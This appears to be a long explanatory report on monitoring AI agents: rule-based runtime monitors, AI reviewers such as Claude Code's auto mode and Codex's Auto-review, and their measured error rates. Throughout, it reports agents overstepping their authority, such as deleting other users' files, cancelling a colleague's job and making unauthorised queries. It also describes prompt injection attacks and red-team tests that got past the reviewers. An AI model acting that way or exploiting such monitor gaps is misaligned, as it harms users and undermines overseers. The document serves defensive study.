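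A provider can also update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A change to a tool can alter the consequences of an action even if the agent behaves as before. After Railway began delaying the erasure of volumes deleted through its API, a request like the one that destroyed PocketOS's database became reversible. New users can also change the success rate of an unchanged agent by bringing a different mix of requests. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of simple requests and 50 percent of difficult ones, its overall success rate falls from 86 to 74 percent when difficult requests rise from 10 to 40 percent of the total.

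To detect drift, operators can run each new version on a fixed set of requests, including tests built from past failures, as OpenAI does. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, acting or asking a person:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses. A high value may reflect an improvement, so people have to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. Operators also need to score correctness separately, because the measure counts right and wrong answers as the same type of outcome.

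Some differences are due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers to the same request 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. This makes single failures hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper suggests that the provider changed the model without announcing it, but ordinary variation could also explain the failure. Running the old version twice on the same requests shows how much disagreement to expect without an update.

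Monitors that compare runs with normal behaviour also need a new baseline when the model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new version, until the agent passes validation again. This is expensive for a busy service and does not help with unannounced updates. Operators can look for those by running the fixed requests on a schedule, but they also have to keep drawing random samples from live work, because fixed requests cannot reveal a change in the users.

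## Fixed rules that check each action before it runs

Scoring can reveal that an agent cancelled a booking against company policy, but only after the booking is gone. When a policy is clear enough to write as code, the runtime can check each proposed action against it and block any that violate it.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking each action before it runs predates AI agents by decades. In 1972, a study by James Anderson for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may carry out each operation it attempts. Every operation must pass through the monitor, the program it checks must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

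The first condition may not hold even though a model can act only through the runtime, because a monitor covers only the channels that its builders connected to it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, say that their monitor, FORGE, has no control over network connections that an agent's code opens directly. They also require the facts that reach the monitor to be accurate. For example, a rule against paying strangers does not work if the monitor has the wrong list of known payees.

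The third condition is the main reason to use fixed rules. Nobody can verify how a language model will respond to every possible input, but people can read a ten-line rule, and it always returns the same result for the same input.

### Runtime verification

Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal specification, which is a set of rules in a language with an exact meaning. It only has to decide whether the run so far obeys the rules, not prove what the system will do in every situation. This suits agents because nobody can predict exactly what a model will do next.

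Kekatos and colleagues write one such rule in temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events:

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

Here □ means "at all times", ∀*a* means "for every *a*" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The rule requires an approval before every destructive action.

To apply the rule, software first converts each tool call into a type of event. In one recorded run, an agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the record. The first two calls produce no event. The third counts as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor applies the rule exactly, but the conversion is rough, because the software treats the third call as an approval only because the tool's name contains "confirm", without checking whether anyone agreed. Kekatos and colleagues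 found that this keyword matching agreed with labels assigned by hand on 47 of 54 tool names.

This kind of monitor can block forbidden actions, such as refunds that the policy rules out, but it can't ensure that desirable ones happen, such as refunds that customers are owed.

### One check, step by step

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules with three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the predicate is a condition that must be true for the rule to apply, and the enforcement is what happens then. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a new colleague called Bob. In plain pseudocode, the rule is:

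```
WHEN the agent proposes a money transfer
IF   the recipient is not a verified family member
THEN pause and ask the user to confirm
```

The check proceeds as follows:

1. The model requests the transfer tool and supplies an amount and a recipient.
2. Before the runtime executes the request, AgentSpec looks for rules that a transfer triggers, and finds this one.
3. It runs the predicate, a short function that looks up the recipient and returns true or false.
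4. If the recipient is a verified family member, the predicate is false and the transfer goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, the runtime pauses and asks the user, who allows the transfer or cancels it.

A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or tell the model to reconsider.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the predicate. If the function compares only first names, it will approve a payment to the wrong Bob, so it needs an account number, and somebody has to maintain the list of verified accounts. A vague policy such as "Be careful with large payments" is harder to turn into a predicate, because someone must first decide what counts as large.

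In tests on a simulated household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. On a coding agent, they intercepted over 90 percent of risky programs. The checks added only milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results show that the rule language can express such rules, but not that a company would think of the right ones in advance. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87 percent of the risky code and 71 percent of the household hazards.

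### A rule that needs memory

The transfer rule needs only the pending action and a list of accounts. A rule such as "no external message after reading confidential data" also depends on what the agent did earlier. The simplest way to enforce it is with a two-state machine. The machine starts each run in the open state, which allows external messages. When the agent reads confidential data, the machine moves to the closed state, which blocks external messages until the run ends.

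| Step | Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the public price list | Open | Allow | Open |
| 2 | Email the price list to a supplier | Open | Allow | Open |
| 3 | Read the confidential salary file | Open | Allow | Closed |
| 4 | Save notes in an internal folder | Closed | Allow | Closed |
| 5 | Email the price list to a supplier | Closed | Block | Closed |

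The agent proposes the same action in steps 2 and 5, so no rule that checks one action at a time could allow the first and block the second.

Blocking step 5 may well be a false positive, since the price list is public. The machine blocks the step because the salary file is now in the model's prompt and parts of it could end up in the email. The machine can also miss a real leak. If the notes from step 4 contain salaries, a second run could start in the open state, read the notes and send them out. To prevent this, the monitor has to attach its memory to the data as well as to the run.

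### Progent, FORGE and Tether

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent to the actions its current task requires. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Nobody can write these rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's task and proposes changes after each tool result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect at once unless they permit something the old ones did not, in which case they need approval.

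In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding the tools for this, and the change waits for approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow only that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this leads the model to propose a policy that allows the forwarding, the solver detects that the change would permit more, so it does not take effect without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, only 6 percent of updates needed approval. The approver still has to distinguish legitimate expansions from malicious ones, although both appear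 as a request for one more tool.

FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each item to everything that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that can follow such links over any distance. The rule against leaks includes these lines:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
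```

The first two lines mark an item as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on something tainted. The third blocks an external message that is tainted and carries a secret. FORGE traces secrets the same way it traces taint. Within a single conversation, these rules work much like the two-state machine, because FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every message in the prompt.

The graph is more useful with several agents because it can show which of them received a secret or an approval. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for evidence linking drugs to health outcomes. Each session needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

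Progent and FORGE both examine the action the agent requests, but a command that runs a script does not show what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Google DeepMind, addresses this by running each command on a temporary copy of the file system. It records the operating system calls the command makes, holds back its network requests, and translates what it observes into simple actions such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

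Tether also attaches a sensitivity label to each file. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Passing the data through temporary files does not remove the label. The agent can still upload unrelated public files, since copying the inventory did not put the inventory's contents in the prompt.

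| | Progent | FORGE | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rules can refer to | Tool names and arguments | Actions, identities, approvals and chains of influence | Files, network destinations, privileges and sensitivity labels |
| History kept | Current list of allowed actions | Graph of messages, calls and results | Labels on files and on the agent's prompt |
| Several agents | Guards each agent's calls but does not track influence between agents | Tracks influence between agents | Built for one agent |
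| Security | On AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded instead of 39.9%; on ASB, another security benchmark, 3.9% instead of 70.3% | Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9% on AgentDojo | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope |
| Task success | Maintained, according to Shi and colleagues | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% on harmless AgentDojo tasks | Blocked something in 4.7% of harmless runs |
| Delay | No model call to check an action, but one to update the policy | Typically under 1 millisecond per check; average AgentDojo run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds | Tracing slowed the experiments noticeably |

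The security figures cannot be used to rank these systems. FORGE started from a lower attack rate than Progent, partly because the agent in FORGE's test already had another defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without that defence the rate was 25.2 percent, still well below Progent's starting point, so the two tests must have differed in other ways too. Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action, which excludes runs with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined Tether's 24 rules using benchmark runs, so new attacks might succeed more often. They estimate that no formal monitor could catch the harm in 22 to 28 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark, because it lies in the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

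FORGE's results on AgentDojo depended heavily on the choice of rule. Palumbo and colleagues first tried a policy that blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the prompt. Attack success fell to 0.6 percent, but the agent completed only 33.2 percent of harmless tasks. The policy in the table instead checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's target came from. It let through slightly more attacks and nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, though the agent still completed far fewer than it did without FORGE.

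Tether also shows how hard it is to verify a whole monitor. Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their policy meets seven requirements, such as never sending secret data to an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether translates operating system calls correctly, which they did not prove. The researchers also had another agent attack the system. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version, because the tracing had gaps, but no longer succeeded after two rounds of repairs.

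### Predicting a violation

A rule that forbids collisions is little help to a driving agent if it triggers only when it is too late to brake. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene earlier by estimating from the current state how likely a violation is.

ProbGuard describes each moment of past runs as a state made up of a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of the stove coming on is 31/184, or about 17 percent. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition, because a transition missing from the records may still happen.

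These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that a robot with the stove on turns it off with probability 0.8 and leaves the kitchen with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. If *K* is the probability of remaining safe from the kitchen and *A* the probability from outside, then:

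*K* = 0.8 + 0.2*A*

*A* = 0.7*K*

The solution is *K* ≈ 0.93 and *A* ≈ 0.65. If the threshold for intervening is 0.8, the monitor acts as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, before it has broken any rule.

In driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the model to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept task completion at 80 percent of its original level. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting. Each check took up to about 100 milliseconds.

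Neither setting resembles that of an agent with access to a company's databases, where one request can cause the whole loss and danger may not build up gradually. The estimates also depend on future runs resembling past ones, so they could be wrong for a new model version or when an attacker steers the agent into unusual behaviour.

### When checks raise task success

Blocking an action usually seems to trade usefulness for safety. In their July 2026 study, Reddy and colleagues found a case in which it improved both. They gave the airline agent from tau2-bench, the customer service benchmark, four short checks that read the database before a change:

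- The agent may cancel a reservation only if its fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it.
- Changes to baggage must follow the allowance and price rules.
- The number of passengers on a booking cannot change.
- The agent must read a record before changing it.

When a check rejected a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else. Over five runs of each of the 50 tasks, the checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from 8 to 26 percent. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a check rejected something, on which the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The change on the other tasks could have been chance.

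All 161 cancellations blocked by the cancellation check were real violations, but only 2 of the 42 baggage changes blocked by the baggage check were. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly the whole gain to the cancellation check, but this is less certain than the gain itself, because removing that check from a larger set lowered success by only 2 percentage points. They wrote the checks for the same tasks they tested, and did not try putting the rules more forcefully in the prompt instead. If a check crashes, their software lets the action through, which a strict reference monitor would not do.

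By contrast, Im's three gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes on the same benchmark, even though such changes occurred in 19.3 percent of airline runs without gates. The most likely explanation is that Reddy and colleagues' code read the database directly, while Im's gates relied on an abridged record. The studies also measured different outcomes, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

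FORGE's results on tau2-bench are closer to those of Reddy and colleagues. Averaged over three newer models, success on airline tasks rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, although one model did slightly worse. On retail tasks, the average rose by only about one point. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit on retail tasks, and explain that the retail tools already reject many forbidden changes. A company that controls its own tools may find it simpler to build the rule into the tool than to add a separate check.

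### Rules on recorded attacks

In an October 2026 study, Kekatos and colleagues tested whether a few general rules could catch attacks without knowledge of the application. They wrote five rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program for runtime verification. No agent ran during the tests, so the results show which actions the rules would have flagged, but not how an agent would have responded to a block.

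The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine several harmless-looking tool calls. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3 percent of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. At these rates, if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, the rules would raise about seven correct alarms and 2,900 false ones in 10,000 runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but should not block actions.

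The false alarms occur largely because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval for a type of action flags every action of that type. In banking tasks, where legitimate users also move money, the rules flagged 97 percent of successful attacks and 79 percent of harmless runs.

A rule that flagged only payments to accounts missing from earlier records caught 70 percent of banking attacks, down from 79 percent with the general payment rule, but it reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent. Planted text later defeated this rule. The repaired version gave the same results on ordinary recordings, so a company that tested without an attacker would have had no sign that the original was unsafe.

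Gaps in the rules also limited detection. In 136 STAC attacks, the final action, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar, belonged to none of the five types.

### Harm made of permitted steps

Some harmful runs contain no single action that a rule would forbid. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that arranges evacuations of wounded soldiers. It makes four requests:

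1. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It changes the cargo list. The field for the type of load still contains the word "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each request is allowed on its own, but together they misuse the medical emblem, because a protected aircraft may not carry ammunition. To refuse the fourth request, a monitor has to combine the aircraft's location, the earlier grant of the marking and the meaning of the cargo description.

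The proposed system uses a separate monitor for each of these and combines their verdicts before an action takes effect. In simulation, the combined monitors stopped every attack without a false alarm, but using only one or two of them let many attacks succeed. In another simulation, with a planner that ignored the policy, most missions reached a forbidden state without the system and none did with it. The planner still found a permitted way to finish after about four in five refusals.

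These results come from constructed scenarios in which the forbidden outcome was already written down. Military law defines such an outcome for medical aircraft, but most companies have no comparable list of harmful combinations, and a monitor cannot block a combination that nobody has described.

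## AI reviewers that approve or block actions

A fixed rule can check only the conditions written into its code, but whether a user authorised an action often depends on what the user said. In one case adapted from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user told an agent, "cancel my job." The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This would have been right if the job belonged to the user, but would have destroyed a colleague's work if it didn't. A rule could check who owns each job, but it would also block a user who gave a good reason for cancelling a colleague's job.

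*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files that developers had written for Claude Code and found 870 security rules in them. Built-in controls could enforce about 4 to 16 percent of these rules, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a developer can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" with a setting that blocks the command, but no setting can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because the built-in controls match commands and file paths and do not read what the agent is committing. Yan did not count checks that developers would have to program themselves, such as a scanner for secrets, so fixed checks could enforce a larger share of the rules.

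An AI reviewer is a separate model call that reads the user's words and a proposed action, then approves or blocks it. Even people find this judgement hard. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 changes in simulated office work. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority either way.

### Claude Code's auto mode

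Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans for Claude Code in August 2026. It handles a proposed action as follows:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rule that forbids the action or requires a person's approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that these rules take effect before the reviewer is involved.
2. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Claude Code ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost any program.
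3. Edits to files in the project folder also run without review.
4. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a model that gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If the filter flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
6. Claude Code runs the action if either stage approves it. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, and repeated denials bring in a person.

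In Anthropic's first tests, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of real overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. The second stage cannot lower the miss rate because it re-examines only the actions the filter flagged.

The reviewer's prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletions, disabling logs and searching for usable credentials. The reviewer must judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. Companies can add rules, exceptions and trusted locations. According to Anthropic's documentation,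 the reviewer by default trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project listed in its settings.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had approved it. It withholds the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send credentials to an outside address, the reviewer can recognise without reading the file that the user never asked for this.

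Anthropic also tested other arrangements. When the reviewer could also see the explanations and results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. When it couldn't see the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The main drawback of withholding results is that the reviewer cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. By August 2026, Anthropic was giving the reviewer some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command could discard.

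Auto mode also reviews handoffs between agents. An agent treats a task from another agent as a user's request, so a reviewer that saw only the receiving agent's work would consider every task authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handoff, then checks the receiving agent's actions before that agent returns its results. If the second check finds a problem, auto mode only issues a warning.

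*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, reports that auto mode allowed every action tested when the user's own message asked for it. A reviewer that works this way gives little protection to a user whom someone has tricked, like the employee in Anthropic's February test. Anthropic now has a category of "hard denies", including sending code or secrets to outsiders, which the reviewer should refuse even when the user asks for them.

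### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks only actions that the agent's sandbox doesn't already allow. By default, the sandbox lets the agent read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but gives it no network access. To go beyond these limits, the agent has to request permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

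This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions with their results. It can also look things up, although it rarely does. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore confirm that a job number came from a real search, but it can also be exposed to text planted in a search result.

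After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the exact action. The reviewer then considers the action again, and can still refuse if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The proportions depend on the kind of work and the sandbox's setup.

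The reviewer saw only 7 percent of the actions in this snapshot, so the protection depends heavily on where the sandbox's limits lie. For example, an agent can delete the wrong file inside its permitted folder without approval. Some users also switch both protections off. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that this happened most often when users ran Codex with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

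### The companies' own error rates

Both companies published test results for early versions of their reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Recall | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by April 2026) | 52 real overeager actions; 10,000 real actions | 83% | 0.4% |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% | |
| Auto-review, using GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort (April 2026) | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | |
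| | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% | |
| | Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors | 96.1% | |
| | Real requests that users had approved | | About 0.9% |

OpenAI tested its reviewer on synthetic cases of overeager actions and Anthropic used real ones, so these figures do not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better at catching them. The 99.3 percent recall covers only attacks that run external code, leak secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2 percent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer succeeds if it would reject any action in a harmful run, so it gets several chances. The 0.9 percent only approximates a false positive rate, because users sometimes approve harmful actions.

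Anthropic's reviewer missed nine of 52 overeager actions, a sample so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 percent. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10 percent would miss nine or more of 52 actions about 7 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 25 percent would miss nine or fewer about 13 percent of the time. Anthropic would need about 600 overeager actions to measure the rate to within 3 percentage points. Those are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. The false positive rate is much more certain, at between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

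In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated a single earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

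### Why most blocked actions are harmless

If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, auto mode's first error rates give about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones, so only about 17 percent of blocked actions are harmful. (That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence.)

In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, the recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the harmful share of blocked actions is:

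*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of blocks that are correct depends strongly on *p*, the fraction of actions that are harmful, and nobody has measured *p* well. About 68 percent of blocks are correct if one action in 100 is harmful, but only 2 percent are if one in 10,000 is.

The formula also helps explain why there are two stages. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the fast filter alone would block about nine of them, along with 849 harmless ones. The second stage removes about 800 of the false blocks but lets through roughly one more harmful action. The remaining false blocks usually cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

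But the number of denials is weak evidence of how much harm a reviewer has prevented. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10 percent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". False positives alone could produce that figure. If every session had 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, and the reviewer wrongly denied 0.4 percent of harmless actions, the chance of at least one denial in a session would be 1 − 0.996^26, or about 10 percent. The same caution applies to OpenAI's snapshot, because a reviewer that refuses 0.9 percent of the requests users would approve would deny six or seven of 720 even if none were harmful.

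### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. Many requests left it unclear how far the agent should go, and each test system contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions (81 percent).

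Of the 115 misses, 51 were actions the reviewer never examined. They were edits to records that the test systems kept in the project folder, where the agent could make changes without review. Anthropic exempts project edits because version control keeps them easy to inspect, but this reason is weaker when the files control a live system. Of the actions it did examine, the reviewer missed 70 percent of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32 percent of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17 percent, since they designed the requests to be difficult.

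In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests in November to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, another coding agent. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so, and the reviewer let the agent delete someone else's.

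Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions to the reviewers again, without running them:

| | Claude Code 2.1.311 | Codex 0.164.0 | Qwen Code 0.26.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's model | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.7 Max |
| Out-of-scope actions approved during the original runs | 13 of 24 | 78 of 84 | 28 of 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions approved on resubmission, limits unstated | 67% | 92% | 80% |
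| Out-of-scope actions approved on resubmission, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked on resubmission, limits unstated | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked on resubmission, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The reviewers became safer and less obstructive once they had the limits. The figures for Claude Code are rough, because its reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs with the original requests.

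Giving the reviewer a stronger model did not reliably reduce misses. When Yang and colleagues switched Codex's reviewer to GPT-5.6 Sol, its misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Switching Claude Code's reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 reduced its misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because that model declined to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so it also blocked harmless work.

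The original approvals may not all have been mistakes, since the reviewers could not have known the unstated limits. Still, Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat the agent's choices as unauthorised unless the user has approved them, and a vague request is weak grounds for deleting somebody else's files. Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took these limits from the answer key, and real users may forget or not know some of them.

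The study also tested whether reviewers miss less when they see the results of earlier actions. Across nine models given the same test, adding these results cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 percent when the limits were stated, but did not reduce misses overall when they were unstated. With the limits stated, the effect was largest for job cancellations, where the miss rate fell from 60 to 4 percent. A cancellation command contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. These findings weaken Anthropic's case for withholding all results but do not refute it, because Yang and colleagues did not plant hostile text in what the reviewers read.

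A reviewer can also identify an action as unauthorised and still approve it. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. In one set of tests where the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then repaired auto mode's reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again. The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to and so could not have tuned the reviewer to catch. On these, the repaired reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss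 rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic does not report a false positive rate for the repaired version, so the improvement may have come with more false blocks.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises the question of when a reviewer should act. The reviewer can block a risky change as soon as the agent writes it, but this stops some work that would never have caused harm. Waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to catch it.

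Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This does not show that Anthropic has the better reviewer. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Without Auto-review or the sandbox, they succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's protections stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test also used Codex 0.144.5, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its article that OpenAI had since replaced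 that version of Auto-review. The test did not include either company's browser extension, which has built-in safeguards.

The 720 attempts without a success are also less conclusive than they look, because they covered only 72 different scenarios. On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attacks succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that some attacks do succeed.

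### Objections to the evidence

One objection is that the companies are testing their own products. After Anthropic published its August results, Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. Apollo and Trajectory Labs are separate companies, but Anthropic worked with one, commissioned the other and published the main figures from both. Academic researchers ran the tests on ambiguous requests and found much higher miss rates. But those requests were much harder than most real work, so neither set of figures measures how often a typical user's reviewer fails.

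Another objection is that synthetic cases differ from real use. The companies need them because real harmful actions are rare, but results on them could overstate or understate how well a reviewer performs in practice. Auto mode missed 5.7 percent of synthetic attempts to leak data and 17 percent of real overeager actions, possibly because an attempt to send secrets to a stranger is easier to recognise than a helpful action that goes slightly too far. Apollo's tests used deliberately malicious attacks, which may understate performance instead.

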